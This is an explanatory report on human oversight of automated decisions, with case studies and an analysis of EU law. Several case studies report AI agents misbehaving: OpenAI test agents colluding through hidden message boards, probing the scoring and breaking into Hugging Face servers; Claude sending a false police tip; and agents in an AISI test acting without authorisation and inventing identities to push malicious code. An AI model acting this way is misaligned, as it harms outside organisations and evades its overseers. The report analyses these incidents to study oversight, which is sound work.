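The Norwegian trial's comparison was planned in advance and covered a longer period, so a single event like the suspension in Poland is less likely to have distorted it. But the trial also lacked a group that never used AI, and it could have missed a moderate loss of skill, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial also left out smaller growths, which may be the ones a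 less attentive doctor misses. In the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

The evidence that AI makes doctors worse at working without it is therefore weak, at least for colonoscopy over months or a few years. Both studies followed doctors who had performed at least 100 colonoscopies, presumably mostly without AI. Neither tested doctors who have used AI since they began training, the nearest equivalent to the future plant operators Bainbridge worried about.

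## Case reports: how unsupervised errors turned into harm

Inquiries into single failures trace an error from the first wrong decision to the people it hurt, which is seldom possible with records of ordinary work. In most of the seven cases below, someone had enough information to recognise the error before most of the harm occurred, but didn't look at the information or didn't stop the machine. In two of them, officials had also approved the faulty method, so checking individual decisions more closely might have prevented only part of the harm.

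### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because its software kept trading after it had filled its customers' orders. The software split each order into smaller ones, sent them to exchanges and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. A person could do this for one order, but Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, far too much to do by hand.

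The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a routine update in which a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new program started the old one on that server. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded and never retested the function, so Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete. The software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

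Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the order software and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusual number of shares piling up. But their monitoring screen lagged on busy days and did not display the firm's limits, so staff had to know them already. No software enforced the $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted shares. That account also held shares from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

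Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while the software went on trading, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight bore the loss, but its trades also moved share prices, so some other investors paid too much and others too little. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

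The SEC thought that a second technician's check, or a procedure for monitoring the emails, could have prevented the loss. The case for the second check is stronger, because the technician would only have had to compare the code on eight servers, and any mismatch would have been an error whatever its consequences. Someone reading the emails would have had almost an hour and a half to act, but would have needed to realise that an obscure message about a disused function meant trouble. Judging how likely that was would require knowing how many similar messages staff received on mornings when nothing was wrong.

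Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders. This was a failure of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, and Knight could have avoided it without anyone having to react within 45 minutes.

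### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

Uber let its cars drive themselves because it was developing a product and needed to test it on real roads, not because driving was too complex or too dull for people. The tests still created a dull job, because an operator had to watch a car that drove itself competently most of the time. Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each car. After that, one person had to watch both the road and the system.

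The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each change erased the record of her movements it would have used to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before it hit her, which left the operator no time to respond.

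Uber had also turned off the car maker's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so the operator was the last safeguard. She had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her at a lower speed. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

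Of all these cases, this one gives the best reason to think that an attentive operator would have prevented the harm, because the operator only had to look ahead and brake. It's harder to say how often a real operator would have been watching. In Parasuraman's simulator experiments, people became complacent within about 20 minutes when the machine's reliability stayed constant, and Uber's operator had driven the same route dozens of times. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, so it had little idea how attentive they were.

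### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and their employers' records. Each comparison was as simple as the income check at the imagined benefits agency, but there were so many that the work was tedious and expensive for staff to do.

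A discrepancy between an employer's records and a claimant's is not evidence of fraud, because the employer may have made a mistake or the records may cover different periods. For example, employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. Spreading a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks could make someone appear to have worked while claiming benefits, when they had earned all the money before losing their job.

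In many cases the only person who could catch such a mistake was the claimant. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits. Those found guilty had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest. The agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

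The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the results in 2017.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate was about half as high when staff took part. If staff had achieved the same rate in all the automatic cases, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false findings of fraud. But the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. The table overstates how much staff helped if they received the cases with the clearest evidence, and understates it if they received the most doubtful ones.

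The figures also come from the agency's own review rather than an independent audit. At an earlier stage of that review, covering 22,427 of the automatic findings, the agency had put the error rate at 93%. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud had still been overpaid through an honest mistake.

However one adjusts for these problems, 44% is a terrible error rate for cases a person had handled. It suggests that staff often accepted the software's conclusion, or saw only the information it was based on. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did better when scores were wrong, but they had listened to the calls themselves.

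The false findings continued for about 22 months, and their effects lasted much longer. Some people lost wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

### Robodebt

Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, based on a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything. Officials tested the scheme in 2015, expanded it in 2016 and stopped relying on the calculation in November 2019. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

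Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual figures. Robodebt used a method called income averaging, which divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. They earned A$26,000 in total, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat that A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt.

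Before the scheme, compliance officers followed up such discrepancies one at a time, often by asking employers for payroll records. They sometimes used averages too, but they completed only about 20,000 reviews a year. Robodebt made it possible to start about 20,000 a week by leaving out the officer's investigation, and the government expected to save a great deal of money. Recipients had to prove that the average was wrong, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier.

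Many people recognised the error. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet the next year did not mention their advice. Recipients complained from the start, and newspapers reported their complaints from late 2016. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that an average alone could not establish a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding decision, but the department did not appeal and carried on with other people's cases. The government conceded in the Federal Court 32 months after the ruling that a debt of this kind was invalid.

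When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it noted that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The settlement cancelled or refunded the debts and added A$112 million. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

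### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks that measured how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road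 ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

People noticed signs of trouble several times before anyone stopped the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the later alerts did not know how significant this was |
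| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Another alert, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It shut out the intruders and announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
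| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack | It told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The staff who investigated on 27 June found the right test and the message board. They understood much of what they saw but did not judge it serious enough to stop the test, which ran for another week until the service crashed. The repairs on 5 and 6 July happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had built a new one by 8 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

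OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to shut the tests down. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few days, mostly over a weekend. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained passwords and similar credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with the models and data it offers to the public. But the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

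Nobody could have read everything the agents did as it happened, and even the investigators had so much to read afterwards that they had to delegate to AI. Hugging Face used AI to detect the break-in and again to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' work, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

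OpenAI had left the automated reviewer it uses in its commercial products out of the tests to measure what the models could do without the usual safeguards. After the incident, it ran the reviewer on a sample of the agents' work, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is good evidence that closer supervision was feasible, although, as in Anthropic's experiment with testers, it doesn't show how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged.

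The outside investigation was not fully independent either. OpenAI set the dates and questions, and could remove non-public information. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But they mostly examined 7 to 13 July, which leaves out both the June alert and the activity that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI is therefore the main source on who noticed what inside the company, and when.

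### A false tip and a refused change

The Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder from an AI model on 18 July 2026, but learned of it only on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, suggesting it might have information about a case.

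People often hand repetitive work to machines, such as inventing tasks for one web page after another, and having someone approve every form would slow that work down. Nobody stopped this form before Claude sent it, and it could have misled detectives or raised a family's hopes. It did neither because the tip site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them where to look.

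A person did stop an AI agent's most serious action in another test that month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

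In the most serious case, an agent proposed adding malicious code to a public software project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but it takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it. The agent invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

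The maintainer had several advantages over the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who blocked only about 14% of dangerous commands. Maintainers know their own project and have to live with whatever they accept. They also have no deadline, and if they do nothing, the change does not go in. The maintainer was supervising the project, not the agent, and so did not depend on AISI or the agent for information. Still, one refusal is not enough to estimate how often maintainers catch malicious code. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

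AISI's own staff were slower to notice the unauthorised actions, which took place between 25 and 28 July. They found out only on the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test. It said it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI had announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack four days before AISI's agents first took unauthorised actions.

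### How the cases compare

| Case | Who was in a position to catch the error | Where supervision mainly failed | How long it lasted | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Staff with emails and a monitoring screen | Coverage, then timely stopping | 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
| Tempe | One operator | Coverage | 5.6 seconds | A woman's death |
| MiDAS | Often only the claimant | Coverage, and detection where staff took part | 22 months | About 44,000 false findings of fraud |
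| Robodebt | The recipient, then lawyers and a tribunal | Timely stopping | Over 4 years | A$751 million wrongly collected, and severe distress |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's security and research staff | Detection | 8 weeks from the first sighting | Stolen code and credentials |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Coverage | 81 days until the police knew | None known |
| AISI's test | AISI, and a software maintainer | Coverage at AISI | Up to 4 days | None found |

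The amount of computation a decision took was not the main reason people delegated it in any of these cases. Knight needed speed, while Michigan and Australia wanted to get through simple comparisons cheaply. OpenAI's and AISI's agents did work on hard problems, but their supervisors did not have to solve those problems to see that attacking another organisation was wrong. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that repetition and volume weaken supervision than that complexity does. That may partly be because people are less likely to notice and investigate errors in complex decisions, such as a delivery route that is 10% too long.

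Outsiders often found the problem first or did the most to stop it. Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Welfare recipients and their lawyers challenged Robodebt while the department defended it. A volunteer outside AISI refused the malicious code. People who suffer from an error have a strong reason to notice it, but they aren't reliable supervisors. Many of the people MiDAS accused never saw the questionnaire, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

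An error's duration was a poor guide to how hard it was to stop. People had anywhere from seconds to years to act, and they used the time badly at both extremes. Knight's staff had too little time to find the cause, but they did not need to know it to disconnect the software. Robodebt's officials had years to act and several clear explanations of what was wrong.

### Missing supervision and bad policy

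Some of this harm came from decisions that nobody approved, and some came from machines doing what officials wanted. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a careful reviewer, following the organisation's own instructions, would have rejected the decision. Knight's staff would have rejected the unwanted trades, Anthropic would not have approved a false tip, and OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company. These three cases were failures of supervision, even though the companies' earlier choices made them more likely.

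Uber chose to delay emergency braking and to leave one operator alone in the car, which made an attentive operator essential but also made inattention more likely. Those choices would have been careless even if nobody had been hurt. But nobody at Uber wanted the car to drive on towards a pedestrian, and an operator who was watching would have known to brake.

In Michigan, the agency's rules allowed it to infer fraud from a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire, so a reviewer who followed them might have let many false findings stand. This may partly explain why so many errors remained even when staff were involved. To prevent such errors, the agency would have had to change what it counted as evidence of fraud as well as add reviewers.

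Robodebt is the hardest case to classify because the harm came from the policy of averaging people's incomes, which was unlawful whether software or people carried it out. If the government had hired thousands of officers to average incomes by hand, each would have divided by 26 and reached the same false debt as the software. A supervisor who checked their work against the scheme's instructions would have found no error.

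But automation also removed the officer's investigation, the step most likely to expose a false average, and that was how the scheme saved money. The government could send so many letters only because no one supervised individual cases. Officers could not have pursued that many people, and some would have asked for payslips or objected to what they were doing.

Lawyers, the tribunal and senior officials also supervised the scheme at a higher level. They did not need to examine each debt, because one faulty rule had produced them all, and those who examined it found the fault early. Nobody with the power to end the scheme acted on their findings. Robodebt is therefore most accurately described as a policy failure that automation made much larger. Counting all 433,000 people as victims of unsupervised software would exaggerate what human review of each case could have achieved, since the reviewers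 would have worked for the same department under the same instructions.

### How far case reports can be trusted

Inquiries start from a failure, so they cannot show how often delegation goes well. Knight's software, for example, had carried out about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares without losses close to that morning's. Inquiries also tend to cover harm that is sudden, large or illegal. A program that underpays a million people by a few pounds each might never lead to one.

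The agent tests at least have a known number of runs. In AISI's test, 112 of the 122 runs involved no unauthorised action. But AISI had removed the usual restrictions, and a mistake in some runs led the agent to think it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. The share is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

A count of incidents also depends on how thoroughly people look. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and in late July reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems without permission. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company found only after realising that its first search had missed a batch of records. The total could still rise.

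In most cases, it is also uncertain whether a person watching would have prevented the harm. The NTSB considered what an attentive operator would have done, but the realistic alternative was an ordinary operator after hours of uneventful driving. At Knight, people intervened and made the losses worse. At Michigan's agency, staff were wrong in 44% of the findings they took part in. AISI's test is the only case in which a person demonstrably stopped a harmful action, and nobody knows whether another maintainer would have done the same.

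After the event, investigators can easily pick out the 97 emails or the alert of 27 June because they already know what those messages meant, but the people on duty had to spot them among everything else they received. A fair assessment of Knight's staff or OpenAI's would include the alerts that they were right to ignore.

Few of the inquiries compare the automated systems with the people they replaced. Human drivers also kill pedestrians, and Australian officers sometimes averaged incomes before Robodebt. Michigan's review comes closest, but it compares software alone with software and staff together, and leaves out the staff who had previously worked without the software.

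## Legal analysis: rules that require a human overseer

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of harm from automated decisions by requiring human supervision. In the European Union, data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Neither law specifies how many errors the overseer should catch or how long a check should take.

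### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) called this a prohibition in principle in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, so a decision can break the law even if the person never objects.

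The rule has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. In each case, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A government can therefore pass a law that lets software decide benefit claims alone, as long as claimants can reach a person afterwards.

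The word "solely" also gives organisations an obvious way to avoid the rule, which is to have someone sign each decision. In guidance from 2018, European data protection authorities tried to prevent this by requiring meaningful oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues object in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that neither the law nor the guidance specifies which arrangements would qualify.

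### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her its data about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

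The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 if it played "a determining role" in whether a bank granted credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumers credit. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank generally could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

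The refusals alone do not show whether anyone checked the score, just as the share of VioGén ratings that Spanish police kept does not show whether officers checked those ratings. Later cases may therefore depend on evidence of what the bank's staff did.

The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among national governments dropped the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The wider package then had to be negotiated with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applied.

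### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, among other things, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

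These duties are much more about detecting problems and stopping the system in time than about how many decisions a person reviews. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to look at each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule may not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under the law. In Skitka's study, pairs of students caught no more errors than individuals did, but the pairs watched together, so separate checks might work better.

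Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and public benefits. An amendment published nine days earlier postponed the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems already in use by public authorities.

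Whether Article 14 applies also depends on what counts as "high-risk". *Essential Services*, the European Commission's collection of examples, classifies software that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefits as high-risk, along with software that only flags suspicious applications for a case handler. But software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid falls outside the insurance category, so a European insurer could probably use a system like Cigna's without meeting Article 14. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It therefore probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's division by 26, although Article 22 of the GDPR covers simple software too.

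Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making required federal departments to rate, on a four-level scale, how seriously a decision could affect people. Software could decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person had to make the final decision at the upper two. This is clearer than a duty to make oversight possible, but a legal requirement does not ensure that the person thinks independently, as the 1.2-second reviews at Cigna showed.

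### A clerk with six seconds a case

Suppose the imagined benefits agency is in an EU country. Its software, trained on past cases, recommends whether to pay or stop each claim, and a clerk accepts or rejects the recommendation. At six seconds a case, she handles 3,600 in a six-hour day. She rejects 36 of them, or 1%.

Stopping someone's benefits clearly affects them enough for Article 22 to apply, so a dispute would be about whether the software decided alone. The agency would point to the clerk's authority to refuse. A claimant could reply that nobody can exercise that authority meaningfully in six seconds, barely enough time to open the file. This argument seems strong, especially if the agency's records confirm that the clerk hardly ever opens one.

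The claimant could also use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the recommendation plays a determining role. This argument is less certain because that case involved a separate company whose customers could not explain its scores. Here, the same agency produces the recommendation and acts on it, so it cannot avoid explaining the result by saying that someone else produced it. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems used to prepare decisions after the judgment, but a regulator's opinion does not bind the courts.

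If Article 22 applies, the agency will probably need a national law that authorises the software to decide. With such a law, it could have the clerk deal with objections instead of confirming every case. If the software stops 100 payments a day and 20 claimants object, she has 18 minutes for each. She would probably recognise far more of the errors in those 20 cases, but nobody would look at the other 80.

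Once the AI Act's rules apply, the software's provider could largely meet Article 14 with clear explanations, a warning about automation bias, and buttons to overrule and stop the system. The agency causes the shortage of time, so that problem comes mainly under Article 26, which does not mention time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file, and that nobody can properly monitor the software at this pace, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

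The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may help an inspector find out how fast the clerk works. Without such evidence, it is easy to assume that a person assigned to supervise the system actually does so. An article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes companies that cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

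### What the rules assume about people

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found three types. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and a third type requires officials' involvement to be meaningful.

Green argues that all three assume people can supervise algorithms, although research suggests that people mostly cannot. He also thinks the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about its software by promising that a person will check the results, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

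The experiments on automation bias and rare errors support the first criticism, but child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did correct many wrong scores. How well people can supervise depends on the evidence they have and the conditions they work in, and a general requirement for oversight does little to ensure that either is adequate. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because a policy's text cannot show that an agency would have rejected the software if it had been unable to promise human review.

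Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed supervision works. The public would have a chance to review the case before the agency could use the algorithm. Before giving clerks the job of supervising, the claims office would have to test whether they can recognise wrong recommendations in six seconds.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticises the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and expect the strengths of both. A person and a machine working together also have problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias.

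Crootof and colleagues want regulators to decide first what the human overseer is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. These roles need different conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs evidence and time, while someone who explains a decision to a claimant needs to understand the reasons and be able to listen. The clerk with six seconds can do neither job, but she could still stop the whole system if it suddenly recommended stopping payment in every case.

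They propose instead to regulate the whole system of people and machines, as engineers and regulators do with railways and nuclear reactors. They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what not to do. Some of the same criticism applies to the final Act, but its duties on training, authority and support mean that an office cannot comply just by naming an overseer.

### Ways in which a human check can fail

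Chiodo and colleagues use ideas from the theory of computation to classify arrangements by how much the person can change the result. Their three arrangements might look like this in the claims office.

| Arrangement | What the clerk does | A likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Lets the recommendation proceed or stops it | She approves from habit or does not dare to object |
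| Endpoint action | Chooses the outcome after the software has finished | She misunderstands what the software shows her |
| Involved interaction | Answers the software's questions throughout the assessment | She tires, or her answers turn out to make little difference |

The paper also sorts failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Giving a clerk six seconds per case is a workflow failure, even if the resulting mistake looks like the clerk's. The categories came from consultations with start-ups and a comparison with earlier research. They are useful as a checklist, but they do not show how common each kind of failure is.

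Chiodo and colleagues think the law should encourage involved interaction, because each question gives the person some insight into what the machine is doing. It can also make a large choice manageable, since twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million options, far more than anyone could read in a list. But each decision then takes more human attention, which busy offices lack. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes responsibility harder to trace, because the result depends on a long exchange between person and machine.

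### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the person's expense. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which attention focused more on the pilots than on how automation had shaped their skills and their task.

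The operator of Uber's test car fits the description only partly. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and she received three years' probation after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber's choices had made her inattention more likely, but she had some control, since an attentive operator could probably have prevented or reduced the harm. The clerk fits the description better, because if she approves a wrong recommendation, the records will show her name beside it, although no one could have checked the claim in the time she had.

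Naming an overseer can therefore give a company less reason to fix its system. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Their framework also gives compliance staff and developers a role in oversight, so that the person checking individual decisions is not the only safeguard.

The courts could also divide liability. Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from a 2006 British case about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working for several employers. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the judges made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. Parliament changed this rule for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible employers. Parliament's rule might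 also be better for victims of automated decisions, because they would not lose money if one of the companies had gone bankrupt.

### What a weak overseer can still do

Even a human overseer who misses most errors gives people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. A claimant can explain to a clerk that two people share a name, which may be impossible on an online form. Appeals work best if the person hearing them has time and did not approve the original decision. They do little for claimants who never learn they can appeal, and Robodebt continued for years even though people complained.

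An overseer can also correct errors in individual cases. At Michigan's unemployment agency, fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff took part. If even a small part of that difference was due to the staff, they spared some people a false accusation. Even if human review fails on average, that is no reason to remove it from an office where it catches serious errors at little cost.

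The third benefit is delay. An agency that must pay for human review has to expand its use of software more slowly, which gives people more time to discover a faulty rule. But at six seconds a claim, reviewing a month's 40,000 claims takes 67 hours instead of 2,000, so the requirement barely slows the agency down. To get much of this benefit, the law would have to protect the time reviewers spend on each claim.

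These replies justify keeping people involved, but not relying on them to catch errors. An agency that wants a person to hear appeals should not cite that person's presence as evidence that its software is safe.

### Decisions that people should keep

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2025 that people should not delegate certain decisions to machines, however much training, time or power to stop the machine its supervisors have. On this view, people should decide what to delegate before deciding how to supervise it.

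Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose basing the level of human supervision on risk. AI would decide routine matters alone, work under supervision where risks are moderate, and only support a person who makes the final decision where risks are high. In that supporting role, AI could still recommend an answer. If people follow most recommendations without checking them, their final decisions may be little more than approvals of the AI's.

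Risk may also be the wrong basis for deciding when to require a human overseer. A life may depend on an airbag controller's decision, but engineers can test the controller beforehand and agree on what counts as an error. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment is less dangerous, but supervisors have no agreed standard for checking the answer. Claimants may reasonably want a person to make that decision, even if people are no more accurate, because a person can listen, give reasons and answer for the judgement.

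A ban would also have drawbacks. Clerks can be prejudiced or inconsistent, and a claimant who waits three months for a human decision may be worse off than one who gets an imperfect automated decision today and a prompt appeal. The agency could reduce the delay by letting software collect the documents and check the dates without suggesting an answer. A clerk would then need more than six seconds per claim, because they would have to form a view of the claimant's reason.

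## Trials of ways to restore supervision

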